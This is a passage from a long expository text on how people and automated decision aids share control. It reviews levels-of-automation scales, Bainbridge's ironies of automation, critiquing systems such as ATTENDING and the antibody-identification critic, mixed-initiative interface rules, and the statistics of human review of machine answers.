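The better default depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. If the bearing really is failing, running on may destroy a pump worth $50,000. If the thermometer is faulty, a needless stop spoils a $10,000 batch. Let p be the probability that the warning is correct. For the warnings nobody answers, stopping is cheaper on average when

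p × 50,000 > (1 − p) × 10,000

which means when p is above one in six. A designer who chooses between levels 5 and 6 is taking a position on this sum, whether or not anyone works it out.

### Consent and exception

In *Aviation Automation* (1997), Charles Billings, who studied aviation safety at NASA, distinguished management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's agreement before it takes an important step, from management by exception, in which it goes ahead unless the pilot objects. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6.

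An airliner can use both on one flight. The flight computer may calculate the best point to begin a descent, but on many aircraft the descent won't start until the pilot selects a lower altitude. The autopilot then levels off at that altitude without further input from the pilot.

Billings saw management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, as a way to keep pilots aware of what the automation was about to do. But agreeing takes attention, and a pilot who has to approve fifty routine steps may stop reading them. Management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot intervenes, saves that effort but requires her to notice an unwanted action in time, usually while she is doing something else. Consent is the safer default only if she understands what she is agreeing to, and a record of button presses is not enough to confirm that she does.

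### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, questioned whether a person could supervise an automated system at all. She wrote mainly about process plants such as refineries, where designers automated normal operation and expected the operator to deal with whatever went wrong.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, mostly monitoring and taking over.
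2. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the plant behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its state.
3. People acquire and keep all of these by controlling the plant.
4. The operator of an automated plant seldom controls it.
5. Takeovers come when something is wrong, so they demand more skill than normal operation does.

Automation therefore gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the plant could do well. Better automation makes the problem worse because she gets even less practice.

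Bainbridge supported her argument with examples from control rooms. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the plant for months may have become a novice again, unable to tell whether a swing means that the plant is faulty or that the last correction was misjudged. Manual operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which nobody can do before an emergency. Bainbridge also thought the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

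Bainbridge gave two reasons why operators cannot be relied on even to watch the plant and call for help. First, people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, as Norman Mackworth had found in wartime vigilance experiments. Making operators write down readings every hour doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Second, if a computer is used because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She can only assess whether they look acceptable, using the same human judgment that the designer considered inadequate.

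Some of these claims are better supported than others. Mackworth's participants watched a pointer for rare double jumps, and a control room usually offers more variety, so half an hour is a poor guide to the exact limit there. Bainbridge based her claim about operators' attitudes partly on one plant, where managers had to be present at night to stop staff switching to manual control. Some evidence also favoured automation. She cites Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

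The argument also has less force where nobody needs to take over. If stopping the plant is cheap and simple, Bainbridge recommended stopping it automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Processes such as flight are harder because they can't simply stop, so someone has to stabilise them. For these she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. She also wanted automatic controls to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a leak can hide it until it is too large to correct. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn so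 little from the job.

### Taking over when the automation fails

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made a series of navigation decisions for a car journey, with or without a simulated expert system. There were five conditions:

- participants decided alone;
- the system recommended and participants decided;
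- the system acted if participants consented;
- the system acted unless they vetoed it;
- the system decided and acted with no part for them.

Then the expert system failed and everybody had to decide unaided.

After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. The delay was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness by asking participants questions about the situation. People in the automated conditions had noticed the basic facts about as well as the manual group, but they understood less of what the facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on a problem to passively following a solution they were given.

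This supports Bainbridge's claim about the up-to-date picture, and it suggests that a person can lose that picture even while looking at all the right information. It provides little evidence about her claim that skills fade, because a laboratory session is too short for anyone to forget how to plan a route. People also took longer, and a few extra seconds that might not matter to a motorist with a map would matter to a pilot.

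Endsley and David Kaber followed this up with a faster task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and compared ways of sharing these jobs between a person and a computer, using 30 participants. Having the computer carry out the chosen option helped most while the automation worked, but participants then recovered worse when it failed. Having the computer select the option reduced workload and improved situation awareness, contrary to the simple rule that people understand less when a machine decides. Results were worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. The effect of automation therefore depended on which part of the work the computer took over, which a single number from 1 to 10 cannot show.

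### Four scales instead of one

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions, based on a simple account of how people process information, and gave each function its own scale of automation.

Acquiring information covers sensing and recording. At a low level, a machine may point a sensor where the operator directs it, and at a higher level it may highlight some readings or filter others out. Analysing information means drawing inferences from it, such as predicting where an aircraft will be in five minutes. Deciding means selecting an action, for which they used a ten-step scale much like the 1978 one. Acting means carrying out the choice. Their example was a photocopier, which can leave the user to sort the pages or can sort, collate and staple them itself.

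In the overheating pump example, measurement and analysis could be fully automatic, the decision could be at level 5, and the action could be automatic once the operator agrees. Another plant could have the same decision level but no thermometer on the bearing, and a single overall level would not show this difference.

Parasuraman and his co-authors intended the model as a procedure for designers. The designer chooses a provisional level of automation for each function and considers how it would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer then revises the levels based on how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be. For future air traffic control, they accepted high levels of automation for acquiring and analyzing information if the equipment proved reliable. They wanted high levels of decision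 automation only where the risk was low. Where the risk was higher, they thought the computer should at most suggest a preferred action.

The four families of design look quite different on these scales. The placements below are approximate.

| Family and example | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive support: Westinghouse planning system | medium; stored figures plus what managers know | medium; calculates what managers request | low | low |
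| Judgmental: PIP | low; people judge each report | high | low in its usual form | low |
| Judgmental: JUDGE | low; people value each target | high | high | high, in simulation |
| Expert: MYCIN | low; the doctor types the facts | high | medium; recommends drugs | low |
| Expert: XCON | high; reads an electronic order | high | high | low; technicians assemble the parts |
| Engaged: ONCOCIN, with the doctor proposing first | low; the doctor enters the data | high | shared | low |

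PIP and JUDGE are closely related but are at opposite ends of the scale for deciding. MYCIN's row, which is high for analysing but low for acquiring and acting, also illustrates Woods's complaint. ONCOCIN is the hardest to place because none of the scale's ten levels has the person propose and the machine criticise.

### The dispute over level scales

Regulators and designers adopted the scales. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard (2003) includes a table of levels, and car makers and the US road-safety regulator use six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. Critics objected that a scale is a poor guide to design, and their favourite example was the driving levels.

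*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) argues that the levels of driving automation describe what the car can do and leave the driver whatever remains. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, notices anything the car misses and takes over at once. The paper compares this with a two-person assignment in which only your teammate has the instructions, but you must finish the work without notice if your teammate can't, and you take the blame if the team fails. This argument applies Bainbridge's first premise to driving. It shows that the tasks left to the driver at level 2 are badly chosen, but a scale that fully described the driver's tasks could still have numbered steps.

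Inagaki and Sheridan's *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018) found a gap at level 3, where the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. The definition assumes that the driver will respond appropriately. Level 3 would include both a car that hands over control whether or not the driver responds and a car that keeps control if the driver doesn't respond, even though the two cars differ in their default and so in who has the final say. The paper concluded that at least one important level was missing.

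Others, such as Shneiderman (2020) in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reject a single scale altogether and treat human control and computer automation as separate dimensions, so a design can score highly on both. A phone's camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the user chooses the picture and the moment. This works because the person and the machine control different things. On any one question, such as whether the pump stops now, only one decision can prevail, so giving the computer more authority leaves the operator with less. The model of 2000 can already describe the camera by giving each function its own level.

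Practitioners complained that levels of automation didn't match their equipment. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) cites a US aviation working group's finding that several airlines had trained pilots to use a strict hierarchy of levels and then dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off independently, and the combinations have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

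Jamieson and Skraaning also dispute the evidence that levels of automation predict performance. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. The harm grew most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students. In those four, and in their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator, the pattern mostly disappeared. The operators' situation awareness even improved with more automation.

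Five is a small number of studies, and most of the zeros in this comparison mean only that an experiment found no statistically significant difference, which is often the case with small samples. The studies give a designer of a nuclear control room good reason to distrust a rule based on studies of students, but they do not show that the trade-off is absent in such control rooms.

Sheridan's defence, which Canellas and Haga quote, was that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". He agreed that the driving levels were poorly suited to their purpose. His defence is fair for the 1978 scale, which described possible arrangements without recommending any. It is less convincing for the 2000 model, which he co-authored. The abstract offers an "objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far, and that claim needs evidence that the model's predictions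 hold in real workplaces.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended that more ambitious claim, arguing that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some of the doubts about its use in design. Kaber, whose criticisms had prompted the exchange, wanted more detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level, and thought designers should keep using the scales until somebody offered a better tool. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a theory whose predictions fail. Research on levels had given them no useful guidance on two questions from their work designing control rooms for highly automated nuclear plants: whether the crew should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that communicates on behalf of them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew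 should handle that communication.

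## Engaged systems: person and computer work on the problem together (1983 onwards)

The designers of engaged systems wanted the person and the computer to work on the same part of a problem and correct each other, as the doctor and ONCOCIN did when the doctor proposed a treatment first. Much of their theory came from Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, and David Woods, who proposed in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (1983) that engineers should design and judge a person and a machine as one system.

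### Judging the pair

Woods calls something a cognitive system if it pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change what it does. People and some programs are cognitive systems. A person and a program working on the same problem form another, called a "joint cognitive system". Its performance depends on how the two work together as well as on how good each is.

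Suppose a doctor and a program each misdiagnose 10 patients in 100. If they give the same wrong answers for the same 10 patients, comparing their answers never reveals a mistake. If they are wrong about different patients, they disagree about 20, and together they could get all 100 right, but only if the doctor picks the correct diagnosis each time they disagree. If she picks correctly in only half of those 20 cases, the pair still makes 10 mistakes, as many as either would alone. A designer can therefore gain more by helping her settle disagreements than by making the program slightly more accurate.

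With Robert Sorkin, Woods had also analysed systems in which an automatic detector alerts a person, who then investigates. They found that the detector and the person can perform poorly together even when the detector is sensitive. Suppose an alarm sounds for 90 per cent of real faults and 10 per cent of normal readings. In the odds form that Edwards used, each alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 9. A cautious designer then lowers the trigger point so that the same detector catches 99 per cent of faults. If the readings follow the usual bell curves, the alarm now also sounds for about 41 per cent of normal readings and multiplies the odds by only 2.4. The absence of an alarm is now stronger evidence that there is no fault, but the operator has to do much more of the diagnosis herself after each alarm.

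Woods wanted designers to find out where people were going wrong before deciding what the machine should do. For example, operators in a control room sometimes fix on one explanation of a fault and stop considering others. In 1985, Woods left open whether a machine that announces its own diagnosis would widen their search or narrow it further. Later experiments tested a similar question.

His standard was demanding because the pair had to do better than either member working alone. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier reviews that people usually decide better with AI assistance than without it, but that pairs rarely outperform the better partner. They think designers have concentrated too much on explanations, trust and screen layout. Their list of design choices also includes who takes the initiative, when the machine offers input, and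 whether it recommends an answer or criticises one.

### The computer as critic

Perry Miller of Yale University built ATTENDING (1983), an early program that criticised a doctor's plan instead of recommending one. It dealt with anaesthesia and was named after the attending physician, the senior doctor in an American hospital who discusses a trainee's plans. The anaesthetist typed in the patient's medical problems, the operation and her own plan. The program then produced a few paragraphs on the risks and benefits of that plan and of reasonable alternatives.

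Suppose a patient with kidney failure needs an emergency operation soon after a meal. The anaesthetist plans to use suxamethonium, which relaxes the muscles within about a minute so that she can protect the airway. A critic could confirm that speed matters, since the patient might inhale vomit. It could then warn that the drug raises blood potassium, which may already be dangerously high in kidney failure, and suggest another fast relaxant.

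A doctor using a critic, unlike one using MYCIN, has already worked out a plan when the program's comments arrive, so she can judge them against it. She also keeps practising the skill she needs to spot a bad comment. The program needs less knowledge, because it can detect a dangerous combination of drugs without being able to choose the best one. According to Woods, such an adviser can warn that a plan lacks something it requires, remind the user of relevant information, and point out side effects and what the user will have to deal with afterwards.

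Critiquing is of little use to somebody who has no idea where to start. Users also soon learn to skip the comments if a critiquing program comments on everything. When the program raises no objection, they can't tell whether the plan is good or the program lacks information about the problem.

### Identifying antibodies in blood

A research group at Ohio State University tested critiquing on a task that hospital laboratories do before transfusions. Red blood cells carry molecules called antigens, and some patients have antibodies that attack cells carrying particular antigens. To identify these antibodies, a technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose antigens are known and sees which samples react.

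Suppose a sample with antigens E and K reacts, a sample with only E does not, and a sample with only K does. The second result rules out an antibody against E, and an antibody against K explains all three results. Real cases involve many more antigens, and a patient may have several antibodies at once. The rule for excluding antibodies can also fail, because a weak antibody may not react visibly with cells that carry little of its antigen. A program that used only this rule would then rule out the correct antibody.

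*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. The work dates from the 1990s, and 2020 is the date of the online edition. The study compared two roles for the computer. In one, it completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the other, the technologist did the analysis while the computer checked for mistakes and commented. Errors were 29 per cent higher when the computer completed parts of the analysis.

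*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) then compared technologists who had the critic with technologists who had no aid. Both groups worked through four cases, and the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer. If the critic had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen by chance fewer than five times in a million. This leaves little doubt that the critic helped, but it does not measure how many errors the critic prevented.

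The researchers had deliberately included a case that went partly beyond the program's knowledge. The group with the critic tended to do better on this case too, but the difference was only a trend. This suggests that a critic with a gap in its knowledge need not worsen its users' performance, the way a program that does part of the work often does. The researchers argue that the technologist can judge each comment because she is doing the whole task and the comment concerns a step she has just taken. However, a single case is weak evidence for how critics perform across all the gaps in their knowledge.

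### Replanning a flight around a storm

In the antibody studies, the computer commented on the person's work. Members of the same laboratory also studied what happens when the computer proposes first. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to change the routes of aircraft already in the air. The pilots came from eight airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three systems.

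With the simplest system, the pilot drew a route by clicking on points on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another system could also, on request, look for the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The most active system proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, but the pilot could still request others or draw his own. With all three, the pilot could see the same weather data and made the final choice.

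Each pilot worked through the same four flights. The table gives the number out of ten who made a particular choice.

| Flight | Choice | Drawing only | Route on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Took the computer's short route north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Missed the faster northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
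| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Went north of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the first flight, the computer's proposed route changed what pilots looked at. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of those who drew their own routes gave it more room. To draw the next leg, they had to enlarge the map near the storm, and could see there how close the direct path came to the forecast thunderstorms. Several then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Four of the ten who drew their own routes worked out detours both north and south, and none of the other 20 did.

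The computer's route on that flight was reasonable, so accepting it did no harm. On the flight from Oakland, the computer clearly helped. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds.

Layton and his co-authors designed the flight to San Antonio to expose a weakness in the program, which treated the weather forecast as certain. Its first suggested route passed between two severe storms that might merge, whereas a western route was safer. Ten pilots received this suggestion automatically, and four took it. Most of the ten did not accept it blindly, since nine worked out routes on both sides of the storms. Some drew a western route but rejected it solely because they noticed moderate turbulence near its end. They then returned to the computer's route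 without checking it for similar problems. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

Layton and colleagues wrote that the design had induced 40 per cent of the pilots, four of the ten, to select a poor plan. This is too strong, because one of the ten pilots who saw no suggestion drew the same eastern route himself, so the difference attributable to the automatic proposal is three pilots. Even if the design made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 30 per cent of the time. The study gives good evidence that an early proposal changes which dangers people consider, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to worse plans.

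The researchers rejected the simple advice to keep people involved by giving them more of the work. One pilot who had to draw his own route to San Antonio went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route required. They suggested that the computer should instead display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them, and warn him when a route passes too close to developing weather. They also saw a risk that pilots might consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one.

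The designers had trouble predicting how their systems would affect users. They had expected pilots who received automatic proposals to think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realized that this would matter on the flight from Portland. They concluded that designers need to work out what a user will look at and think about in each scenario, and then test those predictions.

### When a program should interrupt

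In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the program can initiate an action, so the program needs a rule for when to act by itself, when to ask and when to do nothing. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research derived such a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting, and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

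Let p be that probability. Measure everything against silence, which counts as zero. If the program acts and the user did want a meeting, she gains b. If she did not, she loses c, because she has to work out what happened and undo it. On average, acting is worth

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose acting saves her 40 seconds when she wants a meeting and costs her 60 when she does not. The threshold is 60/100, or 0.6. This is the same comparison as for the overheating pump, but Horvitz added the option of asking. A question such as "Shall I schedule this?" might save 30 seconds when she wants the meeting, since she has to read it and answer, and cost only 10 when she doesn't. Asking beats silence when p is above 10/40, or 0.25. Acting beats asking when

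40p − 60(1 − p) > 30p − 10(1 − p)

which means when p is above 50/60, or about 0.83.

| Probability that she wants a meeting | Average value of acting | Average value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −40 seconds | −2 seconds | stay silent |
| 0.5 | −10 seconds | +10 seconds | ask |
| 0.9 | +30 seconds | +26 seconds | act |

The thresholds depend on the situation. Suppose the user is rushing to finish a report, and any interruption takes another 30 seconds of her time whether or not she wants the meeting. Acting then saves her only 10 seconds if she wants the meeting and loses her 90 if she doesn't, while asking saves her nothing if she wants it and loses her 40 if she doesn't. Asking is therefore never worthwhile, and the program should act only if p exceeds 0.9 and otherwise stay silent.

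An action that is hard to undo has a similar effect. If a wrong invitation would go straight to an important client and do harm equivalent to 10,000 lost seconds, the program should act unasked only when p exceeds 0.996, even if its only alternative is to stay silent. For such actions, the rule almost always requires approval.

Horvitz wanted programs to be able to do part of a task. When LookOut could not work out the exact time of a proposed meeting, it displayed the relevant days in the calendar and left the rest to the user. It also waited longer to offer help when a message was long, because people disliked being interrupted before they had finished reading.

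The calculation depends on estimates that may be poor. A program that reports 90 per cent confidence when it is right only 60 per cent of the time will act too often. How disruptive an interruption is also varies between people and is hard to measure. Averages can hide the effect of a single serious mistake, which may lead a user to switch the program off even though it had saved her time overall.

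### Arguing over a plan

A program that speaks at the right time still needs a way to continue the conversation after the user disagrees. *RADAR-X* shows how this might work for a fire chief planning the response to a small fire. The program suggests a plan that sends small fire engines and has the chief address the press. She would also have sent large engines and posted on social media. She can enter these actions as an alternative and ask why the program did not choose them.

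The program compares its own model of the task with a model of what she believes. It then searches for the smallest set of facts that would show that her alternative is impossible. In this example there are two. Under the program's rules, sending the small engines makes the large ones unavailable, and journalists pick up the news from social media, so she cannot address them separately afterwards. The program doesn't explain the rest of the plan to her.

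The program also treats her alternative as evidence of what she wants, and it can use it to revise the plan in three ways. It can find the workable plan that keeps as much of her proposal as possible. It can show her the pairs of actions that conflict and let her choose between them. Or it can list the largest combinations that would work, at most four in this case, and build a plan around the one she picks. The program is designed to rule out an alternative only if it can prove it impossible, not because it is more expensive, since the chief may have good reasons that she hasn't entered.

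The method makes the strong assumption that the program has accurate information in advance about what the chief believes. It also assumes that the program's own model is correct. If the rule about the engines is out of date, the program will explain, briefly and clearly, why she can't do something that she can in fact do. People who edit a software agent's draft plan before the agent starts work are in a similar position.

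### Passing tasks back and forth

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during the job. A program may take over a task when the person is overloaded and return it when she has time. This is another feedback loop, in which the program measures the person. It can detect overload from events such as a sudden increase in traffic, from mistakes in her work, or from bodily signs such as heart rate.

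Like any feedback loop, a system that assigns tasks according to workload can oscillate. Suppose a program takes over an air traffic controller's conflict checks when she has more than 10 aircraft and returns them when she has 10 or fewer. If traffic varies between 9 and 11, the task switches between them every few minutes, and each switch takes attention. The designer can prevent this by having the program take over above 12 aircraft and return the task below 8. However, the controller still loses track of the conflict checks during the busiest period, when a failure of the program would be hardest to handle.

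Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a version that aimed to keep people alert rather than relieve them. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), participants used a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They steered, managed fuel and watched an automatic system that was meant to handle engine problems but sometimes failed. During the first 40 minutes, all groups missed many of these failures.

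In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly had to do so. Other participants kept the automation throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more failures than before.

This supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of hands-on control in every shift. The system may not need to measure each person, because the fixed ten-minute period also helped. A timetable is also easier to understand than an allocation based on the program's rating of the user's performance. The simulated automation failed much more often than a real engine system would, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit would last if the automation went months without failing.

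Designers also have to decide whether the program or the person controls the transfer of tasks. If the program controls it, an overloaded person doesn't lose time handing over a task, but she may not notice that the program has taken it over. If she controls it, she always knows which tasks are hers, but she may be too busy to ask for help when she most needs it.

### Moderator, generator and decider

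Mary Cummings and Sylvain Bruni, who worked on military planning systems at MIT, wanted a way to describe such sharing. In *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making* (2009), they separated three roles. The moderator keeps the process moving, for example by starting it and determining when to go on to the next step. The generator produces possible solutions, and the decider chooses among them. They gave each role a five-step scale for who fills it, from entirely human to entirely automatic, with equal sharing in the middle.

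Applied to some of the systems described so far, the roles look roughly like this:

| System | Moderator | Generator | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight planner, drawing only | pilot | pilot, with the computer filling in altitudes | pilot |
| Flight planner, route on request | pilot | shared | pilot |
| Flight planner, automatic proposal | shared; the computer starts | shared; the computer goes first | pilot |
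| Antibody critic | shared; the computer interrupts after an error | technologist | technologist |
| MYCIN | computer | computer | doctor |
| JUDGE | computer | computer | computer |

The pilot makes the final decision in all three flight planners, and on the ten-level scale of 1978 they would differ mostly in how many options the computer offers. Yet on the flight from Portland, two pilots in ten chose the computer's route with one system and nine in ten with the others. Changing who generated the first route was enough to change the decision.

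The roles don't describe everything, since each pilot with the automatic planner could still request or draw other routes, and most did on the flight to San Antonio. The table also doesn't show how well anyone performs a role. It is most useful for spotting designs in which the person makes the decision and the computer does everything leading up to it.

### Making people think first

If seeing a proposal early narrows what people consider, an interface can delay showing it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace, and with what, to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong.

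Some participants saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs that the researchers called cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for devices that interrupt a quick judgment. The first design required participants to ask for the advice. The second required them to make their own choice before seeing the advice, then let them change their answer. The third made them wait for the advice. Another group had no AI.

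People using the forcing designs followed wrong advice significantly less often than those who received advice and an explanation immediately. But users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. The benefit was greater for people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, so forcing designs may be least helpful to the people who most need them.

Requiring the person to answer first resembles critiquing, except that the computer may state its own answer instead of commenting on the person's. It also produces the independent judgment an organisation needs to average human and machine forecasts. However, people may become attached to their first answer. Riccardo Fogliato, Shreya Chappidi and colleagues found signs of this in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less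 likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, and they found the tool less useful.

Not every rejected suggestion should count as a success, because people who reject more wrong advice may also reject more good advice. The value of the design therefore depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose a forcing design stops a user from accepting 10 wrong suggestions but also leads her to reject 15 correct ones that she would have got wrong alone. She makes five more mistakes than before, even though her overreliance has fallen.

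The added time depends on the design. The radiologists did not take longer when they had to answer first, perhaps because they would have examined the image anyway. But a compulsory wait of 30 seconds for each piece of advice would take 100 minutes a day from a clerk who handles 200 applications. Delaying the advice only for the 20 most doubtful cases would reduce this to 10 minutes, but the program would have to identify those cases, and it would miss the ones it gets wrong with great confidence.

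Other researchers have moved from delaying a complete answer to helping with the steps before it. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Munich, Zhang criticises decision aids that jump straight to a recommendation. Zhang concludes that people should be able to ask for smaller pieces of help that suit what they are trying to do at that moment, and that a recommendation can be useful but should come towards the end. The pilots who drew a route and asked the computer for fuel and arrival times were already working this way, though some would have benefited from a reminder about the wind.

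Most AI explanations justify the machine's answer without considering what the person was thinking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca and other colleagues had the system predict the choice a person was likely to make and explain how the AI's choice differed from it. This is close to RADAR-X's method, but the user does not have to enter an alternative. In an experiment with 628 people, those who received these explanations became better at making the decisions by themselves than those who received ordinary ones, and their accuracy with the AI did not suffer.

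Most earlier studies had measured only the decisions people made while the aid was on. Turchi and colleagues argue that evaluations should also cover whether people keep and develop their skills, how well the system fits their existing work, and whether someone can later trace who contributed what to a decision. If an aid slightly improved decisions while its users forgot how to make them, it would score well on accuracy alone, but its users would struggle if it failed.

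## How well people use the final say: experiments and accidents (1985 to 2026)

Most of the designs described so far rely on the person with the final say to reject the machine's wrong answers, but she will also reject some right ones. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 of them right. A doctor reviews every reading and rejects 40 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 (5 per cent) of the 900 right ones. She then decides the 85 rejected cases herself and gets 60 per cent of them right.

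| | She rejects 5% of right answers | She rejects 10% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she corrects | 24 | 24 |
| Right answers she spoils | 18 | 36 |
| Right answers in the end | 906 | 888 |

She catches the program's errors equally well in both columns, yet her review adds six right answers in one and removes twelve in the other. In general, let the program give C right answers and E wrong ones. If she rejects a share f of the right answers and a share h of the wrong ones, and decides a share q of the rejected cases correctly, the number of right answers changes by

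E · h · q − C · f · (1 − q)

Here the change is zero when f is about 6.7 per cent. A better program leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil, so she can make fewer false rejections before she adds more errors than she removes. The calculation also gives equal weight to every mistake. When f is 10 per cent, she corrects 24 errors and introduces 36, but her review would still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects do, on average, more than one and a half times as much harm as those she introduces.

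*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), written in the late 1980s and posted online much later, uses a similar equation. In its example, an aid is right 70 per cent of the time and its user 60 per cent. She cannot tell good advice from bad, and accepts half of it. When she rejects advice she has less time left to decide, so she gets only 40 per cent of those cases right. Together they are right 55 per cent of the time, which is worse than either alone. Such a user should always accept the advice or always ignore it. If she can partly tell good advice from bad, and accepts 70 per cent of the good and 30 per cent of the bad, the figure rises to 66 per cent, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the aid.

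### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she reports one of them. Woods suggested in 1985 that the theory could describe people who review a machine's answers. A reviewer's sensitivity is how different right and wrong answers look to her. Her threshold is how suspicious an answer has to look before she rejects it.

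Suppose the doctor's suspicion follows one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. If she rejects 40 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones, the curves are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. The table shows what happens if she changes her threshold for rejecting an answer while her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same.

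| Right answers she rejects | Wrong answers she rejects | Right answers in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 908 |
| 5% | 40% | 906 |
| 10% | 54% | 897 |
| 20% | 71% | 871 |

If she were told to be more vigilant, she would catch more errors, but the hospital would end up with more wrong readings. She can't get past about 908 with any threshold. To do better, she needs either higher sensitivity, for example from a second scan or the patient's history, or more accurate decisions on the cases she rejects.

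Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) found that this threshold was not the best for the alarm and operator together, because the best setting also depended on the operator's workload and how she monitored. A designer could therefore improve their joint performance a good deal by adjusting the alarm to suit a busy operator.

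In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin modelled how the operator should use the alarm's output. If faults are as common as normal readings and the aid is right nine times in ten, whether it reports a fault or not, the operator should agree with a reported fault unless her own evidence favours "no fault" by more than 9 to 1. An operator who overrules it when her evidence favours "no fault" by only 3 to 1 gives the aid too little weight. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people shift their threshold for reporting a fault in the right direction but not far enough, much as Edwards's participants revised their estimates too little when they saw more poker chips.

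### Automation bias

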